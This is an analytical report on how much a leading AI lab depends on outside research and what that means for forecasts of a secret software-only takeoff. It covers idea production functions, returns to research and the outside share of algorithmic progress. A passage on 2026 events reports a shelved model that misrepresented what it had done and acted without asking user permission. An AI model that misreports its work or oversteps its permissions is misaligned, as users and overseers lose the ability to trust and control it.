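# How much a leading AI lab depends on outside research, and what losing it would do to a secret software-only takeoff

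## What research spillovers are and what a lab loses when it goes internal

A research spillover occurs when one organisation's research benefits from work that another organisation did and was not fully paid for. The best-known case in artificial intelligence is the Transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 in the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language networks mostly read text one word at a time. A Transformer relates all the words in a passage to each other at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. OpenAI used the design in its first GPT model in 2018 (the T stands for Transformer). It still had to do a great deal of work on training and scale, but it did not have to invent the design.

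Leading AI labs draw a good deal on published papers, open-source code, models that others release, and the knowledge that new staff bring from universities and rivals. In this report, "the leader" is the single lab whose AI systems are speeding up its own research, and "outside research" is all the relevant research that anyone else does. The leader can speed up its own research in secret but not outside research, yet many forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself treat the two as one quantity.

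### Algorithmic progress on fixed hardware

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets a model reach a given capability with less training compute, the total calculation used to train it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires, so halving the compute doubles A. Its simple yardstick is the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text. That amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means A doubled about nine and a half times, or roughly once every nine months.

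Saved compute is a narrow measure of software progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses "software" to mean nearly everything in an AI system except the hardware, including the architecture, the training algorithm, gathering good data, fine-tuning after the main training run, prompts, and the scaffolding of tools and code around a model. Some of these gains hardly show up as saved compute. For example, training on human feedback turned models that merely continued internet text into assistants that answer questions, and it is hard to say how many doublings that equals.

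A software-only takeoff is a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of algorithmic progress while the stock of computer hardware stays fixed. Forethought calls it a software intelligence explosion. It could move quickly because a lab can run better software on the machines it already has, without waiting for new chips. The scenario begins when AI systems can do every task in AI research and development. Forethought estimates that a cluster that can train a frontier model today can afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so the leading lab would quickly gain a very large research staff. Forethought suggests that the doubling time of software efficiency might then drop, very roughly, from about six months to one or two months. Whether the pace would keep rising after that depends on how fast new ideas become harder to find.

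### The idea production function

Economists describe this with an idea production function. In words: the growth rate of a technology rises with the amount of research that goes into it, and falls as the technology improves, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. The usual form comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. With R for research input (they write I), it is:

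growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra research raises the growth rate at a given moment. Doubling research doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as A grows. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate from the same research by about 29 per cent.

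The ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, combines the two effects. If A doubles while research input R stays the same, A's growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. To hold growth steady, R has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ), or 2^(1/r), which is an increase of about 41 per cent if r is 2 and a quadrupling if r is 0.5. Over the long run, each doubling of research input therefore brings r doublings of efficiency.

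While humans do the research, R grows about as fast as labs can hire. Once AI does the research on fixed hardware, R depends on A itself. In the simplest case a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A, and the function becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and the exponent is positive, so each gain in A makes the next one come sooner, even with no added chips. If r is below 1, growth slows, though it may start out very fast.

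Forethought illustrates this with imaginary papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling lasts 1.5 months, and each later one lasts three quarters as long as the one before. The infinite series of doublings adds up to eight months, at which point efficiency would in theory be infinite, though physical limits would slow progress earlier. The first case corresponds to an r of about 0.6 and the second to an r of about 1.7.

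A lot depends on the assumption that R rises in step with A. It may not, because better training methods do not automatically reduce the compute needed to run a model, and researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the loop into two links: efficiency raises a model's capabilities, and capabilities raise the rate of new algorithmic improvements. They multiply the percentage changes that a 1% change produces at each link, then add the direct effect of A on its own improvement. Acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1, which is equivalent to r above 1 when R rises in step with A. Their rough calibration puts the loop below that threshold for now, though they think it is getting stronger.

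The formula does not specify whose research R should count. Erdil and colleagues warn that a measure of research input can miss spillovers from neighbouring fields, and can be too narrow or too broad. For computer chess, R could include only the people who work on the leading chess engines, or all the researchers in the world who work on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster, because it starts from a lower base. The choice affects a quick estimate of r, which divides the growth rate of A by the growth rate of R. If efficiency doubles four times while the staff of the leading projects doubles four times and the whole field doubles only twice, r is 1 using the leading projects and 2 using the field. The choice matters even more in a secret takeoff, when the leader's own research speeds up and outside research does not.

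### Four meanings of "going internal"

A lab goes internal when it keeps its best models and methods to itself and uses them mainly for its own research. The phrase can refer to four different events: the leader stops publishing, it stops receiving outside work, others stop publishing, or the leader's best models no longer help outsiders do research. The leader loses more from some of these than from others.

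If the leader stops publishing, its rivals and academics lose out first, while the leader can still read whatever they publish. The leader loses out later if others would have improved its methods and published the improvements. Labs already withhold a good deal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that frontier labs typically treat measurements from pretraining, the long first phase of training, as trade secrets. OpenAI released some of its own measurements in November 2026 to support a proposal for shared safety limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

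A leading lab is worse off if it stops receiving outside research, but it doesn't lose access just by keeping its models in-house, because anyone can download a paper. It would receive less if, to protect its secrets, it kept its staff away from conferences and from conversations with other researchers, stopped hiring from rivals, or moved the work to an isolated site.

The leader could also lose other labs' ideas through no decision of its own, if those labs stopped publishing. Rivals might stop to protect their commercial position or because the leader no longer offered anything in return, and a government might restrict what they release. New employees would still bring ideas with them.

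In the last of the four events, the leader withholds its strongest models from outside AI researchers, who use released models in their own work. Forethought mentions analysing papers, writing code and generating training data, and several researchers told Forethought that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had roughly doubled their productivity while programming. That evidence is anecdotal and now old, but it shows how released models can speed up outside research. Outsiders would still publish and the leader would still read their work, but outside research would move only as fast as weaker models allow. The leader would forgo the speedup that releasing its models would have brought. It would forgo less if rivals had models nearly as good, because outside research would then speed up anyway.

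A leading lab that withholds both its models and its methods immediately stops publishing and stops helping outsiders. It can still read outside work, and the rest of the field keeps publishing, unless something else changes.

### What stays and what can stop

Whichever of these events occurs, the leader keeps the ideas it has already absorbed. In economists' terms, algorithmic efficiency is a stock, the amount that exists at a given moment, and new improvements are a flow, the amount added over a period. If Google had stopped publishing in 2018, OpenAI would still have had the Transformer, but not the research Google would otherwise have published later.

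When outside ideas stop, A stays at its current level, so existing models get no worse, but A grows more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the leader's research input comes from outside, that inside and outside research add together, and that λ is 1. Losing the outside half would immediately halve the growth rate. If λ were 0.5, the growth rate would fall by 29 per cent.

The leader would also have a backlog of papers and code that it had collected but never tried, and automated researchers could work through it after new material stopped arriving. In the OpenAI essay, Pachocki says that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that people missed for years, which gives some reason to think that a careful second look at old work would be useful. But the backlog is finite, and researchers wrote it for the models of their time. Knowledge in people's heads is even less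 secure, because the lab loses some of it when they leave.

### Models that stayed inside in 2026

The question became practical in the autumn of 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October (Reuters, in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal in an interview that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission (republished in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*).

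OpenAI shelved the model for safety reasons, and had paused training of its most capable models the week before. The shelving is not evidence that the company meant to reserve the model for its own research. However, Mint also notes that many of the publicly known security incidents with AI agents that year involved internal OpenAI models that the company never intended to release, so internal-only models were already in use.

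Two months later, Axios reported a debate within OpenAI, Anthropic and the wider research community over whether to keep future frontier models for internal deployment only, and whether to train new models at all (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The article drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. By their accounts, both companies already had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

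Mills reports a debate but no decision, and the anonymous insiders may not be typical of either company. One option in the article is to keep the frontier systems inside the companies and let outsiders use them through products for enterprise work, science and mathematics. Outside AI researchers might then still get some help from the models, but on the leader's terms. Whether a lab withholds a model for safety or for advantage makes little difference to spillovers, because academics cannot use it either way.

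It is less clear how much such models already speed up a lab's own research. In the OpenAI essay, Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in the company's pretraining during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. He adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, and he finds it conceivable that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

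## How takeoff models count the world's research as one input

Models of a software-only takeoff usually contain one equation for software progress and one quantity for research. Once the takeoff begins, that quantity represents the leader's automated researchers. But modellers estimate how much progress research produces from a period when people in many companies and universities did the research and read one another's papers. They then apply this relationship, which held for a whole field, to a single lab.

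### From a population of researchers to one lab's AI

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lays out the algebra that several of these models share. Modellers start from Jones's idea production function, in which the research input is L, a population of researchers. They then replace L with C × A, the compute devoted to research times how efficiently that compute runs AI researchers.

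Ord points out that this step leaves only AI labour in the equation, though a modeller could also mix human and AI labour. In Jones's economy, L was everyone who did research, while C × A is only the AI labour running on compute C. If C is the world's compute, the equation describes all labs automating together. If C is one lab's compute, the equation leaves out the lab's own human staff and every researcher outside it, even though λ and β come from a period when all those people contributed.

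A modeller who puts outside research back into the equation has to choose how it combines with the leader's own research. If the two are added, the outside share shrinks as the leader's effort grows, and the long-run path hardly changes. If they are multiplied, because the leader needs both kinds, slow outside research keeps slowing the leader however much AI labour it adds. Ord shows how sensitive such models are to the form of the equation. If A's rate of change is proportional to a power of A above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, but if it is proportional to A × log A, A stays finite at every date while still growing faster than exponentially.

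### Field-wide returns applied to one developer

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a value for r, the returns to research. Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and the measure of effort is the number of human researchers in a field. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Comparing that with the growth in the number of computer-vision researchers gives an r of about 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other problems run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability, a class of logic problem.

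Eth and Davidson also make a much broader estimate. Across algorithms of all kinds, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28 per cent a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. That would put r at around 4, but they give this figure little weight. They raise their estimate to account for gains that training efficiency misses, lower it because hardware stays fixed in the scenario, and settle on roughly 0.5 to 2. All of these figures cover a whole field or something broader, in a period when researchers could use one another's work.

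Eth and Davidson warn that the number of researchers may not match the true research input, perhaps because the average quality of researchers changed. They also estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some kind of AI software research, but that the vast majority do not work on improving the most capable systems. They use this estimate to show how large an automated workforce would be by comparison, but it also means that a headcount of the field is a poor guide to how much research reaches the frontier.

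Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, is explicit about where the automation happens. One developer deploys the AI internally. Thirty equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace every human researcher at the company, so its cognitive labour rises 900-fold. Its compute stays fixed. In the median case, labour and experimental compute have equal weight:

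research input = labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5

Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of software progress by only 2.8, because they duplicate one another's work. If they also think 30 times as fast, the pace rises by another factor of 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28, and Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8.

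Davidson and Houlden apply that factor to a recent doubling time of three months, so software at first doubles about every eleven days. They start from Epoch's estimate that training efficiency across the field doubles every eight or nine months, then shorten it to three months to allow for improvements made after pretraining and for the extra value of more capable models. The speed-up in one company's labour therefore multiplies the pace of the whole field, including progress the company did not produce.

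To estimate r, they start from the same computer-vision figure of 1.4 and adjust it five times. Gains in capability raise it to 2.8, and post-training improvements raise it to 4. Slower growth in experimental compute lowers it to 3, and a fixed scale of hardware lowers it to 1.7. They also expect easy improvements to run out as software advances, which lowers it to 1.2. None of the five adjustments concerns outside research, nor does anything in their list of the model's limitations.

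One of their thought experiments shows how easy it is to take the pooled view without noticing. They ask how much slower AI progress would be if frontier labs had 30 times fewer researchers and each thought 30 times more slowly. A large slowdown would suggest that automation could bring a large speed-up. But the question slows all the frontier labs at once. A single lab slowed this way would lose less, because it could still copy what the others published. By the same reasoning, a lab that speeds up alone gains less than the thought experiment suggests.

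Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that the takeoff fits more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it fits in more than ten years of progress. A year of progress here means the amount AI as a whole has recently advanced each year, from software and compute together.

### Human timelines and wider economies

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote the takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. As Davidson and Houlden describe it, the forecast relies less on r and more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. The forecast then shortens that time to account for AI's help, with a fivefold speed-up from an AI that outdoes the best human programmers and a 417-fold speed-up from one that outdoes the best human researchers.

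Whether such a forecast includes outside research depends on how the forecaster imagines the humans working. If they would spend those years reading new papers and hiring from other labs as usual, the estimate already includes outside progress, and dividing all of it by 417 speeds up the outside researchers too. If they would work in isolation, the estimate should be longer before it is divided.

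Davidson's earlier compute-centric framework, from 2023, covers more of the economy, including hardware research, rising spending on compute, and the effects of partial automation. But including hardware research does not separate the leading developer's software research from its rivals'. Neither does assuming that a developer holds a certain share of the world's compute, because that share determines how many automated researchers it can run, not whose ideas it can use.

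### The calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*

Cunningham and colleagues give the source of each number in their calibration, which makes it possible to trace whose research each one describes. They write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

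Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input gives an estimate of r, the return to research. This estimate is exact only when efficiency grows at a steady rate, because then λ times the growth rate of research input equals β times the growth rate of efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that efficiency triples each year. For research input, they average the growth in the number of researchers and in experimental compute, weighted by each one's share of spending. Staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year in the mid-2020s and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and they round both to a tripling. Research input therefore triples each year whatever the weights, as efficiency does, so the return to research is 1. They effectively leave out the compute that runs AI researchers, because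 they do not know its share of spending and expect it to be small. That may be changing, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The third term uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A doubling of training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume the same rise for a doubling of efficiency. In their units, the third term is 6.5, so the product exceeds 1 only if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

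Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to that threshold by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up, or about 9 per cent per point, which would make the product of the three terms about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that research as a whole speeds up less than the tasks people do with AI.

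The result depends heavily on the growth rates used. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of efficiency growth, from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the largest scale to tenfold a year for the whole of training. The table below applies the same formula to several of them. The last row keeps the tripling but has the number of researchers across the whole field only double each year. It also gives people a third of the weight in research input, close to their share of the cost of training models.

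| Assumption | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.83 | 18% |
| Efficiency triples each year (the original calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 1.14 | 13% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.10 | 7% |
| Efficiency triples, but the field's researchers only double | 1.14 | 13% |

With tenfold growth, the threshold drops below 9 per cent, so even the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining depends on which estimate of progress is right.

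### Field-level output and lab-level input

The calibration combines figures for different groups. The tripling of efficiency is a trend across many developers' language models, in data through 2023. The staff figure covers a few frontier labs, while the chip figure covers the whole world. The fourfold speed-up comes from engineers at one company. Academics and open-source developers helped produce the efficiency gain but are missing from the count of researchers.

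The weighting method would leave out published papers even with better data. A firm that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity, the percentage rise in output that follows a 1 per cent rise in the input. Cunningham and colleagues can therefore use shares of spending instead of measuring each input's contribution directly. But a lab pays almost nothing to read a published paper, so the paper gets almost no weight, however useful it was.

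This omission can bias the result in either direction. If outside research grew more slowly than the labs did, total research input grew less than assumed in the calibration. The return to research for the whole field is then above 1 and the threshold is lower, as in the last row of the table. But if a lab automates alone, its AI raises only its own part of the total, so the lab needs a larger productivity gain of its own to increase total research by the same amount.

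Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows and how much they spend on each research input. Such data would improve estimates by measuring output and input for the same lab. But some of a lab's measured progress would still come from ideas published elsewhere, and attributing that progress to the lab's own staff and chips would overstate what the lab could do without the rest of the field.

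In their model, Cunningham and colleagues let economic output mean either a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue, but they don't make the same distinction between a country and a company for research input.

### Spillovers between kinds of research

Economists include other kinds of spillover in these models. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "direct spillover" for the effect of existing ideas on the discovery of new ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models an innovation network, in which progress in one research sector helps another. For example, better software can help people design chips, and better chips allow more software experiments. The spillovers in this network run between sectors, not between rival firms in the same sector.

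The central result uses a matrix in which each entry gives the percentage by which a 1 per cent gain in one technology speeds up the improvement of another, or of itself. Progress accelerates without outside help if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the overall strength of the feedback, exceeds 1. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in either software or hardware speeds up its own improvement by 0.8 per cent and the other's by 0.3 per cent. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.8 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 per cent, the improvement of each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, so the two together accelerate.

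The same mathematics could describe the leader and the rest of the field. With the same invented numbers, and with ideas flowing both ways, the two would accelerate together. If the leader stops publishing and withholds its models, its effect on the others falls from 0.3 to zero, and their own feedback of 0.8 is too weak to keep them accelerating. The leader can still read everything they publish, but their work adds proportionally less and less to what it already has. The dominant eigenvalue drops to 0.8, and the leader's acceleration fades too. A lab could therefore lose a self-sustaining takeoff while still having access to every outside paper. If its own feedback were above 1, withholding its work would slow the acceleration but not end it.

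### When a pooled series is good enough

Modellers have good reason to pool the data, because estimating r takes many years of figures on both efficiency and research input, and only the field as a whole has a series that long. Labs keep most of their own measurements private, and the frontier labs have not been large for long.

Pooling is also harmless if all the inputs grow at the same rate. If the leader, its rivals and universities each triple their research, total research triples, whatever their shares. A modeller then gets the same estimate of r from one group as from all of them. A forecast based on that estimate can also be sound, provided automation reaches all the groups at about the same time.

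Research staff probably grew unevenly in the past, since universities seldom double or triple theirs in a year as frontier labs have done, and this makes estimates of r less certain. Uneven automation is a bigger problem for forecasts. In 2026, though, the leading labs still seemed to be speeding up together, with large reported gains at Anthropic and a rapid shift of research compute to AI coding at OpenAI. A pooled model describes labs in that position fairly well.

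The world's research can't be treated as one input when AI does most of one lab's research and nobody else can use that AI. The leader's research then speeds up while outside research continues at roughly its old pace. If half of the total had come from outside and the two parts simply add, a tenfold rise in the leader's research would raise the total only 5.5-fold. Cunningham and colleagues expect their shortcut for estimating r to break down in a takeoff anyway, because it requires steady growth.

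A modeller could reply that outside research would hardly matter by then. On Eth and Davidson's figures, the leader would have the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with perhaps hundreds of thousands of people outside, most of them not working at the frontier. If outside research merely adds to the leader's, it soon becomes a tiny share of the total.

But outsiders also supply the results of experiments, which they run on chips that the leader does not own. Davidson and Houlden's equation gives labour and experiments equal weight, so doubling the labour makes up for halving the experiments. The leader has 900 times the labour, so by this equation it could easily make up for the lost experiments. The loss could matter much more if researchers need experiments that no amount of thinking can replace. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how far labour can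 substitute for experimental compute in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

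## How much of frontier labs' algorithmic progress came from outside

The outside share, s, is the fraction of the leader's research input that comes from other organisations when the takeoff begins. Nobody appears to have measured it directly, but researchers have traced well-known techniques to the companies that introduced them, estimated how much training compute the main techniques saved, and compared the efficiency of hundreds of models by developer and release date. These approaches give numbers that resemble s, ranging from below 20 per cent to almost 90 per cent depending on the method and the lab.

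### Who introduced the techniques

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, examined the ten largest language models, by training compute, that had public documentation in June 2023. They listed techniques from a survey of the field, looked for the earliest paper on each, noted where its authors worked, and checked which of the ten models used it. Their final list had 26 techniques that came at least partly from a company and that at least one of the models used. Google introduced 14 of these, OpenAI 5 and Meta 3. The other four include DeepMind's rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data. They count DeepMind separately from Google because it merged with the Google Brain lab only in 2023.

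As a crude measure of each lab's outside share, 21 of the 26 techniques (81 per cent) came from outside OpenAI, 23 (88 per cent) from outside Meta and 12 (46 per cent) from outside Google. Google's techniques were also the most used. Cottier and colleagues recorded 55 uses of them across the ten models, compared with 19 of OpenAI's and 13 of Meta's.

None of the ten models is OpenAI's. Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI had said too little about how it built them. The 81 per cent therefore describes techniques in common use. OpenAI may also have relied on private techniques that no survey could list, which would make its true outside share lower. The list also leaves out techniques that came only from universities, such as Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a network's weights during training. Including those would make the outside share higher.

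The outside share also depends on how the list divides up ideas. The Transformer paper accounts for three of the 26 entries: the general design, its original two-part form, and its way of marking the order of words. If each paper counts once, the outside share is 78 per cent for OpenAI and 52 per cent for Google. Cottier and colleagues call their choices somewhat arbitrary and ask readers to treat this part of their results with "particular caution".

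Their data on training runs are consistent with heavy borrowing. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and by 2023 it had trained a model that they rank as the third largest to date by compute. It could hardly have done so in two years if it had needed to invent the underlying methods, though many of its staff already knew them from working at OpenAI.

### How much compute the techniques saved

Counting techniques gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead weighs techniques by the training compute they saved. Its aim was to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

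They first trained small Transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more or less compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Several of the tested techniques are on the list of 26, including a newer way of marking word order and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input). All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM (an older kind of language network) to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

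That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with training compute. Some of a model's prediction error is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the rest of the error by about 14 per cent in an LSTM and 19 per cent in a Transformer. The Transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at the weaker of the two performance levels compared, 29 times at the stronger one, and by extrapolation about 77 times at the amounts of compute used in 2017.

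The other large gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model. With ten times the compute, their formula calls for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022 found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. The mistake wastes more compute as budgets rise. OpenAI and anyone else who had followed its advice could learn from a rival's paper that they were training inefficiently.

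The table shows the extrapolated gains at 2023 budgets. Because the factors multiply, the shares are easier to read in doublings.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Doublings | Share of the total | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% | Google, 2017 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% | DeepMind, 2022 |
| Smaller changes | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% | Various |

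The total is about 3,360-fold, and the two large changes make up 88 per cent of it. An earlier version of the paper, which MIT FutureTech summarised, extrapolated to the larger budgets of 2025 and put the two changes' share at 91 per cent.

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic got both the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction from outside, so on this measure their outside share is at least 88 per cent. Google without DeepMind got only the Chinchilla correction from outside, so its share is at least 16 per cent. DeepMind without Google got only the Transformer from outside, so its share is at least 72 per cent. The merged company's share is at most 12 per cent. These differences come entirely from where one draws the boundary around a lab.

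The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and training at the 2023 frontier took tens of thousands of times as much compute. If the gap between the two scaling exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller than measured, the total gain could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two changes still account for most of the gain in every case Gundlach and colleagues tried. They also assume that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, which outsiders can't check for many models.

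The 88 per cent is also a share of accumulated progress, while s is about ongoing progress. More than two thirds of the accumulated gain traces to a single 2017 paper, and some of that gain arrived years later because labs trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same methods. The series seems to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but does not improve when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

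A lab that stopped reading papers in 2018 would still have received this delayed gain as its budgets grew. Historical trends therefore count the gain as continuing progress, even though it required no new ideas. Much of it stops once the hardware is fixed, whether the lab is open or secretive. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the pattern as weak evidence against inferring future algorithmic progress from past progress.

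### Shared and private technique between 2022 and 2025

More recent data come from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with the training compute of each and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They then fitted an equation of this form:

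log-odds of the score = constant + b × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds is the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. The period effect is the same for all models released in the same period, and the developer effect is the same for all models from the same company. The remainder is specific to each model. An effect of size e is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(e/b). Since b is 0.79, the 0.69 increase in the period effect from the first period to the last is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 7.5.

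Mertens and colleagues call that 7.5-fold gain shared algorithmic progress. The developer effects vary more. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft and Nvidia get about 61 times as much. Scale still matters most at the frontier, where training compute grew almost 5,000-fold. Scale explains 77 per cent of the performance of the best early model and 88 per cent of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best late one. With chips fixed, though, s depends on how the gains from better technique divide between shared and private.

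The paper compares the smallest models from major developers that reach the same modest score. Google's Flan-UL2 reached it early on, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with about a fiftieth of the compute. Between these two models, shared progress contributed 0.7 to the log-odds and company technique 0.8, so 47 per cent of the combined contribution was shared. Between the best models at the start and end of the period, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, shared progress contributed 0.7 and company technique 0.3, so the shared portion was 70 per cent.

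Neither 47 nor 70 per cent can be taken as the outside share. The 0.8 is Nvidia's developer effect minus Google's. The equation has one fixed effect per company for the whole period, so if Google had also made the later model, the company contribution would have been zero, however much Google had privately improved in the meantime. As Mertens and colleagues acknowledge, private progress over time is counted in the remainder. The 0.3 is likewise OpenAI's effect minus Meta's. When Mertens and colleagues leave out the models whose compute they know only from rough third-party estimates, the best late model is DeepSeek V3 and the company contribution becomes −0.3.

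"Shared" progress, as measured by the period effect, includes more than the leader's gain from outsiders. The period effect rises whenever models in general get better for the same compute, whether every lab read the same paper or several labs separately discovered the same trick and kept it secret. It also includes gains from what the leader itself published. On the other hand, some outside help can end up in the developer effects. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models, whose output a smaller model learns from, among the possible sources of a company's advantage, and the teacher may be another company's model.

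The size of the period effect depends heavily on the models included. Applying the same conversion to their results gives about a 2.2-fold gain for the major developers alone, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain, and about a 50-fold gain for the larger half of those developers' models. In the full sample, the whole gain appears between the first period and the second, which ended in June 2024, and none appears after that. The broad periods and the mix of models in each may explain this pattern, since a real halt in shared progress seems unlikely.

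Most of the 809 models come from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their developers probably rely more on public methods than a secretive frontier lab does. The sample also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it misses much of what the leading labs worked on from late 2024.

Released models also don't show what a lab can do at the time. Magic, an AI company with far fewer chips than the big labs, claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its private recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute of the leading open-weight base models. No outsider has confirmed this. If it is true, a large gain built up over some time without appearing in any published model, and larger labs may well have similar gains.

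### Progress that comes from data

So far "technique" has covered everything except compute. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that calling all of this algorithmic progress is misleading, because most of it comes from better training data. He says that labs largely scaled up models and datasets between 2022 and 2024. He grants that true algorithmic changes had begun to matter more by 2025, and mentions DeepSeek's new attention mechanism, the Muon optimiser and the first successes of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error.

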